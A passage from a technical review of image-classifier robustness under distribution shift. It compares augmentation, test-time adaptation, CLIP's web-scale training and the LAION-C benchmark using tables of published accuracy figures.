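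Self-attention gives less consistent results. One form, squeeze-and-excitation, summarises the whole image and uses the summary to strengthen some of the network's features and weaken others. Hendrycks and colleagues added it to three larger networks. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Network | Ordinary photographs, without | Ordinary photographs, with | ImageNet-R, without | ImageNet-R, with |
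|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 (the smaller version) | 6.8 | 5.9 | 58.0 | 59.6 |

All three networks got better at photographs and worse at renditions. The ResNet-101's increase in rendition error is small enough to be chance, but the other two increases are not. Adding the same component to a ResNet-50 lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 68.2, so the method clearly improves a corruption score but, at least in larger networks, does not help with renditions.

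### Vision transformers and earlier layers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and use self-attention throughout to relate every patch to every other, whereas a ResNet mostly combines neighbouring pixels. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested a widely used transformer, ViT-B/16, and a ResNet-50 on both kinds of shift. At ImageNet-C's highest severity, the transformer averaged about 55.5 percent accuracy and the ResNet-50 averaged 18.2 percent. The transformer was also more accurate on ImageNet-R (59.5 versus 36.2 percent) and ImageNetV2 (75.5 versus 63.2 percent).

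This is weak evidence about transformers as a design. By Recht and colleagues' linear fit, the transformer's 75.5 percent on ImageNetV2 corresponds to roughly 86 percent on ImageNet, ten points above the ResNet-50. A network that much more accurate should lead on all three tests. Sreeram and colleagues were comparing adaptation methods, so they had no reason to match the two networks in accuracy, training recipe or data. When Dünkel and colleagues compared designs of similar size, the standard vision transformer was the least robust.

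Another way to change a network is to use more of what it computes. A classifier normally chooses a class from its last layer alone. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matter*, kept the network fixed and trained a simple linear classifier on the change that each block of layers makes to the image's features. They then combined these classifiers with the usual one:

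$$q_{\text{fuse}} = (1-\alpha)\,q_L + \alpha \sum_l w_l\, q_l(u_l)$$

Here $q_L$ is the prediction from the last layer, $u_l$ is the change made by block $l$, and $q_l$ is the prediction based on that change. The weights $w_l$ and $\alpha$ come from validation images without the shift, so they use no information about the test conditions.

Standard accuracy improved in 71 of 72 combinations of six networks and 12 datasets. De la Jara and colleagues then tested corrupted CIFAR-100 images and two natural collections that mix photographs with drawings and other styles, and found that the benefit varied with the architecture and the type of corruption. A method that almost always improves accuracy on ordinary images can therefore fail to help under shift, on datasets unrelated to ImageNet.

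### Augmentation after DeepAugment

Later augmentation methods mostly use stranger training images. PixMix, for example, mixes training pictures with fractals and with patterns generated to show what a network's internal units respond to. These structured but meaningless additions are meant to prepare a classifier for a wide range of changes.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares PixMix with older methods on several corruption benchmarks and on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in photographs, product pictures, clip art and paintings. A ResNet-50 is trained on some of these image types and tested on another. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

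| Training method | Accuracy on Office-Home | Change from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.2 | n/a |
| AugMix | 68.5 | +0.3 |
| RandAugment (randomly chosen simple operations) | 67.4 | −0.8 |
| Style transfer | 64.5 | −3.7 |
| PixMix | 63.7 | −4.5 |
| DeepAugment | 44.7 | −23.5 |

None of these methods clearly helps on Office-Home, and three make performance considerably worse. DeepAugment and style transfer both helped a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, which fits the view that varied augmentation prepares a network for new artistic styles. The Office-Home results cast some doubt on that view, because Office-Home also includes a change in artistic style.

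The loss of 23.5 points is so large that DeepAugment may have been badly suited to this dataset or its settings. ImageNet has more than a million training images, enough for a network to learn from heavily distorted copies as well as clean ones, and Office-Home has a small fraction of that. The networks already see several styles during training, so augmentation has less to add. Neither explanation has been tested directly here, but the result is a good reason not to assume that gains on ImageNet-R will recur on other collections of art and drawings.

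The 2025 study's own explanation concerns how close the altered images are to the originals. A trained network sits at a low point of its training loss, and that low point is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Altering an image slightly is related to altering the weights slightly. In a network's first layer, with weights $W$, a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ has the same effect as a change to the weights:

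$$W(x+\delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\Big)x$$

A network that is robust to many small changes in its images is therefore also robust to some small changes in its weights. On this account, an augmentation should produce many images close to the original, as AugMix does. Style transfer produces none, and the study reports no robustness gain from it.

That last finding does not hold generally, since style transfer improved Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50 on both ImageNet-C and renditions. AugMix's results suggest that staying close to the original image may help make an augmentation safe to use, but it may not be necessary for improving robustness.

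In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) added a million pictures from an image generator to the training data and used style transfer to repaint many of them in the styles of 1,000 paintings. Generated pictures often have the right shapes but slightly wrong textures, and repainting replaces those textures with arbitrary ones.

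The repainting works on the features that a second network extracts from the picture. If $c$ stands for the features of the picture and $s$ for those of the painting, the new features are

$$\text{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\left(\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}\right) + \mu(s)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the image. The picture keeps its spatial arrangement but takes on the painting's averages and spread, and a decoder turns the result back into an image.

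Repainting generated pictures improved training, even though it made them much worse by the usual measure of image quality, which compares the features of generated and real pictures. On CIFAR-10, repainting every generated picture increases the distance from real pictures from 2.5 to 52.0. On CIFAR-100, accuracy and robustness were highest when Siedel and colleagues repainted 40 to 50 percent of the generated pictures, and repainting generated pictures helped more than repainting real ones.

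Their best networks reached 93.5 percent accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 74.9 percent on CIFAR-100 and 50.9 percent on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They also tested on Mintun and colleagues' less familiar corruptions, but not on a natural shift. Renditions would be the obvious first test because style transfer helped so much there, but the Office-Home results make the outcome hard to predict.

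### Re-estimating a network's statistics at test time

Test-time adaptation leaves the original training alone and adjusts the finished network to the unlabelled images that it has to classify. Its simplest form uses batch normalisation, a step that ResNets apply after most layers. For each feature value $z$, the step computes

$$\text{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

The scale $\gamma$ and offset $b$ are learned weights, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images. An ordinary network keeps using the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on test images. Batch-normalisation adaptation (AdaBN) recalculates them from the test images, for example from each batch of 64.

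Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training images. A value of 6 becomes $(6-4)/2 = 1$ before scaling, a strong signal. If a loss of contrast halves every value, the 6 becomes a 3, which the stored statistics convert to $(3-4)/2 = -0.5$, as though the feature were weaker than average. The halved values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so recalculating the statistics gives $(3-2)/1 = 1$ again.

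The correction is perfect in this example because the corruption changed every value in the same way. Random noise also hides information, which rescaling cannot recover.

Other methods go further and change some of the network's weights. Tent adjusts $\gamma$ and $b$ to make the network more confident, by reducing the entropy of its class probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

which is zero if the network puts all its probability on one class and largest if it spreads it evenly. This needs no labels, but it strengthens wrong answers as well as right ones. Several later methods therefore learn only from images on which the network is already fairly sure.

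Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on the same ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent with no limit on computing time. LAME, NEO and AdaBN need no gradient steps, and the other six update weights.

| Method | ImageNet-C, highest severity | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2 | 36.2 | 63.2 |
| LAME | 17.4 | 36.1 | 63.1 |
| NEO | 22.1 | 39.0 | 63.2 |
| AdaBN | 31.7 | 39.6 | 62.6 |
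| SHOT-IM | 42.4 | 41.4 | 62.9 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 42.1 | 62.9 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 42.9 | 62.9 |
| ETA | 48.4 | 44.5 | 63.1 |
| DeYO | 48.8 | 45.5 | 63.2 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

The nine methods rank in the same order on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Their gains on the two sets correlate at 0.95, and each extra point on ImageNet-C goes with about a quarter of a point on ImageNet-R. Every method starts from the same network, so differences in the original network's accuracy can't explain this.

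On ImageNetV2, by contrast, no method helps. The changes range from 0.0 to −0.6 points, and chance could produce a difference of 0.6 if two versions of the network give different predictions on a tenth of the 10,000 images. The methods probably don't help because these photographs come from the same source as ImageNet and have nearly the same feature statistics, so there is little to correct. Recalculating the statistics from only 64 images may add a little error.

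This is some of the clearest recent support for the claim that corruption robustness carries over to changes in texture and style but not to other shifts. It warrants some caution because it rests on one network and one random seed, and six of the nine methods are closely related.

A second group, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), tested Tent, SAR and ETA on a ResNet-50 in *WISE-ATTA* and got accuracies on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R within 1.5 points of those in the table. ETA was the best of their four label-free methods on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

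On ImageNet-A, none of the four got more than 0.2 percent of the images right. The dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so a method that builds on the network's confident answers has almost no correct ones to build on.

### Where adaptation fails

The averages for ImageNet-C hide losses on some corruptions. AdaBN raised accuracy from 2.6 to 16.7 percent under impulse noise and from 5.4 to 16.9 percent under reduced contrast, but lowered it from 17.9 to 15.1 percent under defocus blur. Running AdaBN on Real Blurry Images would show whether it also lowers accuracy under real blur.

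Sreeram and colleagues also reset the network whenever the corruption changed, which a camera in use cannot do. Huzaifa and colleagues tested Tent on ImageNet-C both ways, and its average error was 56.9 percent with resets and 70.9 percent without. The error on the first corruption was the same in both tests. By the last one, JPEG compression, it was 47.6 percent with resets and 74.9 percent without, because the network had been training on its own wrong predictions. ETA's average error rose less without resets, from 52.0 to 56.9 percent.

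Adaptation also takes time, which is the main subject of the Tempora study. CMF, the most accurate method, needs about four times as long per batch as the unadapted network. If images arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them, CMF can process only a quarter of the batches. When the missed images count as errors, CMF scores 11.4 percent on ImageNet-R, compared with 36.1 percent for the unadapted network and 38.8 percent for NEO.

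Stopping adaptation early can be even worse. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of extra computation for each corruption and then froze the ResNet-50, every weight-updating method except SHOT-IM fell to 0.1 percent accuracy on the remaining images. The statistics these methods had stored by then were not yet reliable. The same collapse occurred on ImageNetV2, where the network had needed no adaptation.

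Vision transformers avoid that collapse because they use layer normalisation, which calculates its mean and standard deviation within each image and stores no batch statistics. AdaBN therefore cannot help them, so adapting them requires other methods. On the ViT-B/16, CMF raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 59.5 to 66.2 percent but lowered it on ImageNetV2 from 75.5 to 74.6 percent. SHOT-IM, which had raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions by 5.2 points, lowered the transformer's by 6.8 points.

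NEO, which adjusts the network's features without updating its weights, raised the transformer's accuracy by an average of about 3.7 points on ImageNet-C and 1.0 point on renditions. Nearly half of the ImageNet-C gain came from one corruption, reduced contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6 to 58.6 percent.

Networks with the same name can also perform very differently. After adaptation with Tent, Huzaifa and colleagues' ViT-B/16 classified 46.6 percent of ImageNet-R images correctly, while Sreeram and colleagues' classified 62.2 percent correctly. The two groups' ResNet-50s were within 0.1 points of each other. Different pretraining is the most likely cause of the 15.6-point gap between the ViTs, which is larger than any gain from adaptation on ImageNet-R.

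### Adapting with a few labels, or with text

Huzaifa and colleagues' own method has a person label a few images as it runs. When the network is confident about many images in a batch, the method selects the one whose predicted probabilities have moved furthest from those of a slowly updated copy of the network. The researchers reason that the network's predictions for that image are still changing and will respond to a correction.

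On ImageNet-R, asking for one label in every fifth batch, or about 90 labels for 30,000 images, lowered a ResNet-50's error from 58.0 to 53.9 percent. One label in every batch lowered it to 51.2 percent, compared with 54.0 for ETA, which uses no labels. On ImageNet-C with resets, the errors were closer, at 51.6 percent with one label per batch and 52.0 for ETA. A few labels thus seem to help more on renditions than on corruptions, perhaps because a label-free method can correct more on corruptions. Huzaifa and colleagues warn that methods that ask for labels get much worse if the labels arrive late.

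CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from the web, allows another kind of adaptation. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts a numerical form of the text's wording separately for each test image. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) lists results for two versions, the second of which, DiffTPT, also uses variants of the test image made by an image generator. The figures are accuracies in percent.

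| Test set | CLIP | Prompt tuning | DiffTPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9 | 63.5 | 65.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8 | 54.8 | 55.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 | 48.0 | 46.8 |

Prompt tuning improves accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 2.6 points, little more than its 2.2-point gain on ImageNet. The gain is much larger only on ImageNet-A. DiffTPT is the better version of prompt tuning on ordinary photographs but the worse one on renditions and sketches, so higher standard accuracy again does not show which method will do better on a given shift.

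### Methods and shifts side by side

The next table shows how the main methods performed on each shift. Positive numbers are improvements in points over the same network without the method or, for the larger network, over a ResNet-50. The ImageNet-C column gives the reduction in mCE for the first four rows and the gain in accuracy at the highest severity for the last three, so the two groups are not comparable in that column. The two approximate ImageNetV2 figures combine Taori and colleagues' results with Recht and colleagues' line. "Untested" means that the study behind the row did not include that test.

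| Method | Standard accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Real Blurry Images | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | −22.3 | −17.3 | −4.7 | −12.9 | untested |
| Self-attention (the CBAM version), ResNet-50 | +1.5 | +6.7 | +0.7 | +2.2 | untested |
| Larger network, ResNet-152 | +2.2 | +7.4 | +5.2 | +4.4 | about +3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix, ResNet-50 | −0.3 | +23.1 | +10.7 | +7.0 | about 0 |
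| AdaBN, ResNet-50 | untested | +13.6 | +3.5 | untested | −0.6 |
| CMF, ResNet-50 | untested | +31.0 | +9.8 | untested | −0.3 |
| NEO, ViT-B/16 | untested | +3.7 | +1.0 | untested | 0.0 |

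## What training on web-scale data changes

AugMix, DeepAugment and the test-time methods all barely changed accuracy on ImageNetV2. Changing the training data produced a much larger gain in effective robustness. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web. They reported that CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75 percent.

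### CLIP on natural shifts and on corruptions

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. During training it sees a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions and has to work out which belong together. Let $u_i$ be the list for picture $i$ and $v_j$ the list for caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. The loss for picture $i$ is

$$-\ln\frac{\exp(u_i^{\top}v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i^{\top}v_j/\tau)}$$

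where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. A matching term covers each caption. The loss is small when a picture is much closer to its own caption than to the others, and methods that learn by such comparisons are called contrastive. Matching a photograph to class texts such as "a photo of a lighthouse" needs no ImageNet training, so researchers call it zero-shot classification.

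*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared zero-shot CLIP models with ImageNet models of the same design. The table lists the percent accuracies for two designs.

| Test set | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 |
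| ObjectNet | 35.8 | 39.8 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 60.1 | 64.9 | 81.8 | 80.3 |

Recht and colleagues' line predicts an accuracy on ImageNetV2 of about 46 percent for the CLIP ResNet-50 and 54 percent for the CLIP ViT-B/16. The two models exceed those predictions by roughly 6 and 8 points, which is their effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found at most 2.1 points among the more accurate models they tested. The CLIP models are still about ten points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than their ImageNet-trained counterparts, so someone who only needed to label such photographs would choose an ImageNet-trained model.

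Wang and colleagues state that CLIP also improves relative robustness on every natural set except ImageNetV2. Their figures support this for the ResNets but not for the transformers, where the CLIP ViT-B/16 is slightly behind the ordinary ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A and video frames.

CLIP showed no comparable gain on ImageNet-C or on images altered by style transfer. Wang and colleagues report that its effective robustness there was similar to that of standard models and its accuracy considerably lower. The average loss they report, 11.8 percent, pools synthetic shifts with adversarial attacks, so it is not an ImageNet-C result. A laboratory choosing between the two ResNet-50s by corruption accuracy would have picked the one trained on ImageNet, which is worse on ObjectNet, renditions, sketches and video.

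Web training also taught CLIP to read text in images, which created a weakness that ImageNet-C cannot reveal because none of its 15 standard corruptions adds text. Wang and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet test image. The ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 68.7 percent of the images correctly, but the CLIP version classified only 22.6 percent correctly and predicted the printed class 40 percent of the time.

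Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet reduces its robustness advantage. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes most zero-shot CLIP models as significantly more robust to natural shifts than their fine-tuned counterparts. Andreassen and colleagues found in 2021 that effective robustness falls almost continuously during fine-tuning.

A model's effective robustness can fall even as its accuracy on shifted images rises. In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 76 percent on ImageNet and from 53 to 65 percent on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues' line predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy of 46.4 percent before fine-tuning and 64.2 percent after, so effective robustness falls from 6.6 points to 0.8 even though ImageNetV2 accuracy rises by 12 points.

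### Captions, loss function or pictures

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the training captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

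To isolate the effect of captions, they needed pictures that had both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The text named the correct class for 94 percent of these pictures. They then trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels, using the same image network for both.

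The retrained CLIP models and the ordinary classifiers followed roughly the same trend line under natural shifts, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP. If anything, the real captions made the task harder. The retrained CLIP reached 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet with real captions and 50.5 percent with captions of the form "a photo of a payphone", while the ordinary classifier reached 48.7 percent. Starting from the original CLIP's text network raised accuracy but did not move the model above the trend line.

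The next experiment instead removed the language from a dataset that does produce robust models, YFCC-15M, which holds 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures. Fang and colleagues started from a network trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered copies of the same picture rather than a picture and its caption. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures with exactly one match, and fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier.

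This model reached 35.7 percent on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 percent on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the YFCC-15M captions, reached 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two models had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of ImageNet models.

The contrastive loss did not explain the gain either, since SimCLRv2 and two other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred variations of the test-time texts, including random words. Some raised effective robustness, but no more than mixing in random guesses would have. They ruled out the number of pictures as the cause based on the earlier finding that training on a random part of a dataset leaves effective robustness unchanged.

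The remaining explanation is the source of the images. Captions matter indirectly, because they let researchers train on varied web images without paying anyone to label them.

Fang and colleagues' evidence is limited because their models were far less accurate than the original CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) raises this point and treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as still open. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) also reopened the question, citing evidence that descriptive captions help once the training set is large enough. Fang and colleagues' experiments are convincing for models with 30 to 50 percent accuracy on ImageNet but less convincing for models at 80 percent, and they do not cover corruptions.

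### Had CLIP already seen the test?

If the source of the pictures explains the gain, we need to know what that source contains. Web collections can include drawings, which ImageNet excludes. If a network was trained on thousands of sketches, its score on ImageNet-Sketch no longer measures robustness to a distribution shift.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, for test images. They found near-copies of 3.1 percent of the ImageNet-Sketch images there, compared with near-copies of 0.04 percent of them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69 percent of the sketches with a near-copy in its training data and 35 percent of those with nothing similar.

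To find out how much this matters, they removed the similar pictures and trained again. They measured the similarity $s$ between two pictures by the angle between their CLIP features. For each test image $t_i$, they found the closest picture in ImageNet's training set,

$$s_i = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t_i, x)$$

and deleted every web picture with $s(t_i, x) > s_i$. The remaining web pictures were no closer to any test image than ImageNet's own training pictures were. The table gives the resulting accuracies in percent. All the models trained on a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million pictures, plus the ImageNet training set.

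| Web pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| 8.3 million, close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.1 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| 12.4 million, close to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points when it was retrained without images similar to them. An ImageNet model with 68.3 percent standard accuracy would get only about 14 percent on sketches, so the retrained CLIP kept about 31 of its 36 points of effective robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches in the training data were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

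The deletion removed only images similar to the test images. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, similar sketches of dogs were removed, but sketches of other animals stayed. A year later, some of the same researchers found that at least 6.4 percent of the pruned collection still consisted of renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes their attempt to remove all renditions.

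They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept realistic fine texture. They used 13,000 of these to train classifiers that sorted the rest, and set the thresholds so that about 98 percent of the pictures accepted into each group belonged there. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs and renditions.

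The next table compares CLIP models trained on 57 million pictures each. It gives their average accuracy, in percent, on five cleaned sets of photographs and on seven cleaned sets of renditions.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

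When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures. The true loss may be larger, because 2 percent of the 57 million pictures, more than a million, slipped through the filtering, and some of them could be renditions.

The 2024 result overturns the 2023 conclusion for drawings and art, although the two sets of numbers are compatible. CLIP needs sketches in its training data, but they don't have to be near-copies of the test sketches. This also supports the warning both groups gave in 2020 about the Instagram networks.

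On photographs, however, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION, averaged over ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Exposure to drawings therefore cannot explain CLIP's gains on new photographs. LAION may still contain more photographs with odd angles and cluttered rooms than ImageNet. That would fit Shi and colleagues' finding that most of the advantage disappears after controlling for accuracy on the web data.

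Neither experiment removed blurred, noisy or heavily compressed images from the training data, so neither shows how much training on such images contributes to web-scale models' corruption scores.

### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that models trained on web-scale data owe a good deal of their performance on ImageNet-C to having seen similar corruptions in training, and that the benchmark therefore no longer tests what it was built to test. Blurred, noisy and compressed pictures are common on the web, so a model trained on web data has probably seen all of ImageNet-C's corruptions. A high score may only mean that the corruptions are familiar to the model.

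They offer three kinds of evidence. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and found images that look much like ImageNet-C's. Recent models get similarly high scores on ImageNet-C. The distance between the feature statistics of LAION and ImageNet-C is about 40, compared with about 70 between LAION and their new test set.

This evidence is inconclusive. The examples show that LAION contains blurred and noisy pictures, but not how common they are. Most of the recent models with high ImageNet-C scores are also very accurate on clean photographs, which would raise their scores anyway. Wang and colleagues, who found no gain for zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-C, suspected instead that its training data lack synthetic images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on LAION with renditions removed, and doing the same with blurred and noisy pictures would show which explanation is right.

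For the new benchmark, Li and colleagues looked for distortions too strange to occur often even on the web:

- mosaic: other pictures of similar average colour replace small tiles of the image
- glitched: parts of the image slide sideways and the colour channels come apart
- vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the image
- geometric shapes: 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars cover it
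- stickers: 100 to 1,200 small patches from other ImageNet pictures cover it
- luminance checkerboard: alternate cells of a grid become brighter or darker

Each has five levels, which Li and colleagues tuned so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess at the highest. The stickers hide about 66 percent of the object at the lowest level and 92 percent at the highest. The source pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. Applying every type at every level to 273 pictures per class gives about 131,000 test images.

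Nineteen students also took the test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives percentage accuracies averaged over the five levels. Random guessing would score about 6%. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest average of any model listed.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best person | Average person |
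|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Average | 19.9 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

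Each student seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2 percent for the best person combines different people's best scores. EVA-G beats that combined score by 12 points, entirely because of the last three distortions. People still did better on mosaics and glitched pictures.

The models' lead on covered pictures may not reflect better recognition of objects. Li and colleagues note that some models classify a picture correctly even when the object is almost entirely hidden, probably by using bits of the background. They also suggest that some models do well on covered pictures because they were trained to fill in hidden patches. BEiT v2, which was trained this way, scored 43.8 percent on pictures covered by stickers, while a CLIP-based transformer of similar size scored 22.4 percent. In that case, training would again resemble the test, as Mintun and colleagues found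 for augmentations, even though the pictures are new. This doesn't fully explain the results, since BEiT v2 scored only 11.8 percent on pictures covered by geometric shapes.

A low score could also mean that the distortion has destroyed the picture. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP-based transformer on 336,000 training pictures with the same six distortions. Its average score rose from about 57 to 88 percent, so most of the pictures still contained enough information to be recognized. The detailed figures are less reliable, because some of them conflict. For the geometric shapes distortion, the main results give the model 64.4 percent before fine-tuning, but its scores in the appendix average only 12.3 percent across the five levels of distortion.

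### Does LAION-C predict natural shifts?

Li and colleagues present LAION-C as "a proxy for unseen challenges", but their evidence is about how difficult it is and how widely it spreads models' scores. Across nine models pretrained on LAION, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other well-known test sets. This wider spread is useful only if it reflects differences that matter elsewhere, and their main results do not include a correlation between scores on LAION-C and performance under natural shifts.

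The LAION-C paper compares its benchmark with ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, which means the two benchmarks put about 83 percent of pairs of models in the same order. LAION-C's ordering of the remaining pairs could add information or mislead.

Standard accuracy is a confounder here too. Across the 16 image classifiers that Li and colleagues list in detail, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the LAION-C average is about 0.95, so ImageNet accuracy alone could predict most of the LAION-C ranking. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can still differ, however. Two vision transformers with 85.4 and 85.5 percent on ImageNet scored 36.4 and 47.1 percent on LAION-C. Testing whether the second is also better on ObjectNet or in real fog would help show how well LAION-C predicts robustness to natural shifts.

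### Multimodal models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. Li and colleagues gave them 48,000 of the distorted pictures and asked them to choose one of the 16 classes for each. Both did better than the average person and much worse than EVA-G. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the multimodal models of 2026 would do.

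These results also don't show whether robustness to corruptions correlates with robustness to natural shifts among models trained on web-scale data. Li and colleagues tested two synthetic benchmarks, and used only ten images per class for the multimodal models on ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of shift, but they compared CLIP with ImageNet models as groups and did not examine whether the CLIP models most robust to corruptions are also the most robust to natural shifts. The 2025 results on prompt tuning cover CLIP under natural shifts only.

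Repeating the 2020 analysis on multimodal models would take more than rerunning its code. Calculating effective robustness requires standard ImageNet accuracy, which Li and colleagues do not list for GPT-4o or Gemini. Shi and colleagues' correction does not help because it requires access to the training data, which is private for these models. A partial workaround is to compare raw accuracy on photographs taken after the models finished training. The training data then cannot include copies of the test images, though the models may still be familiar with their style.
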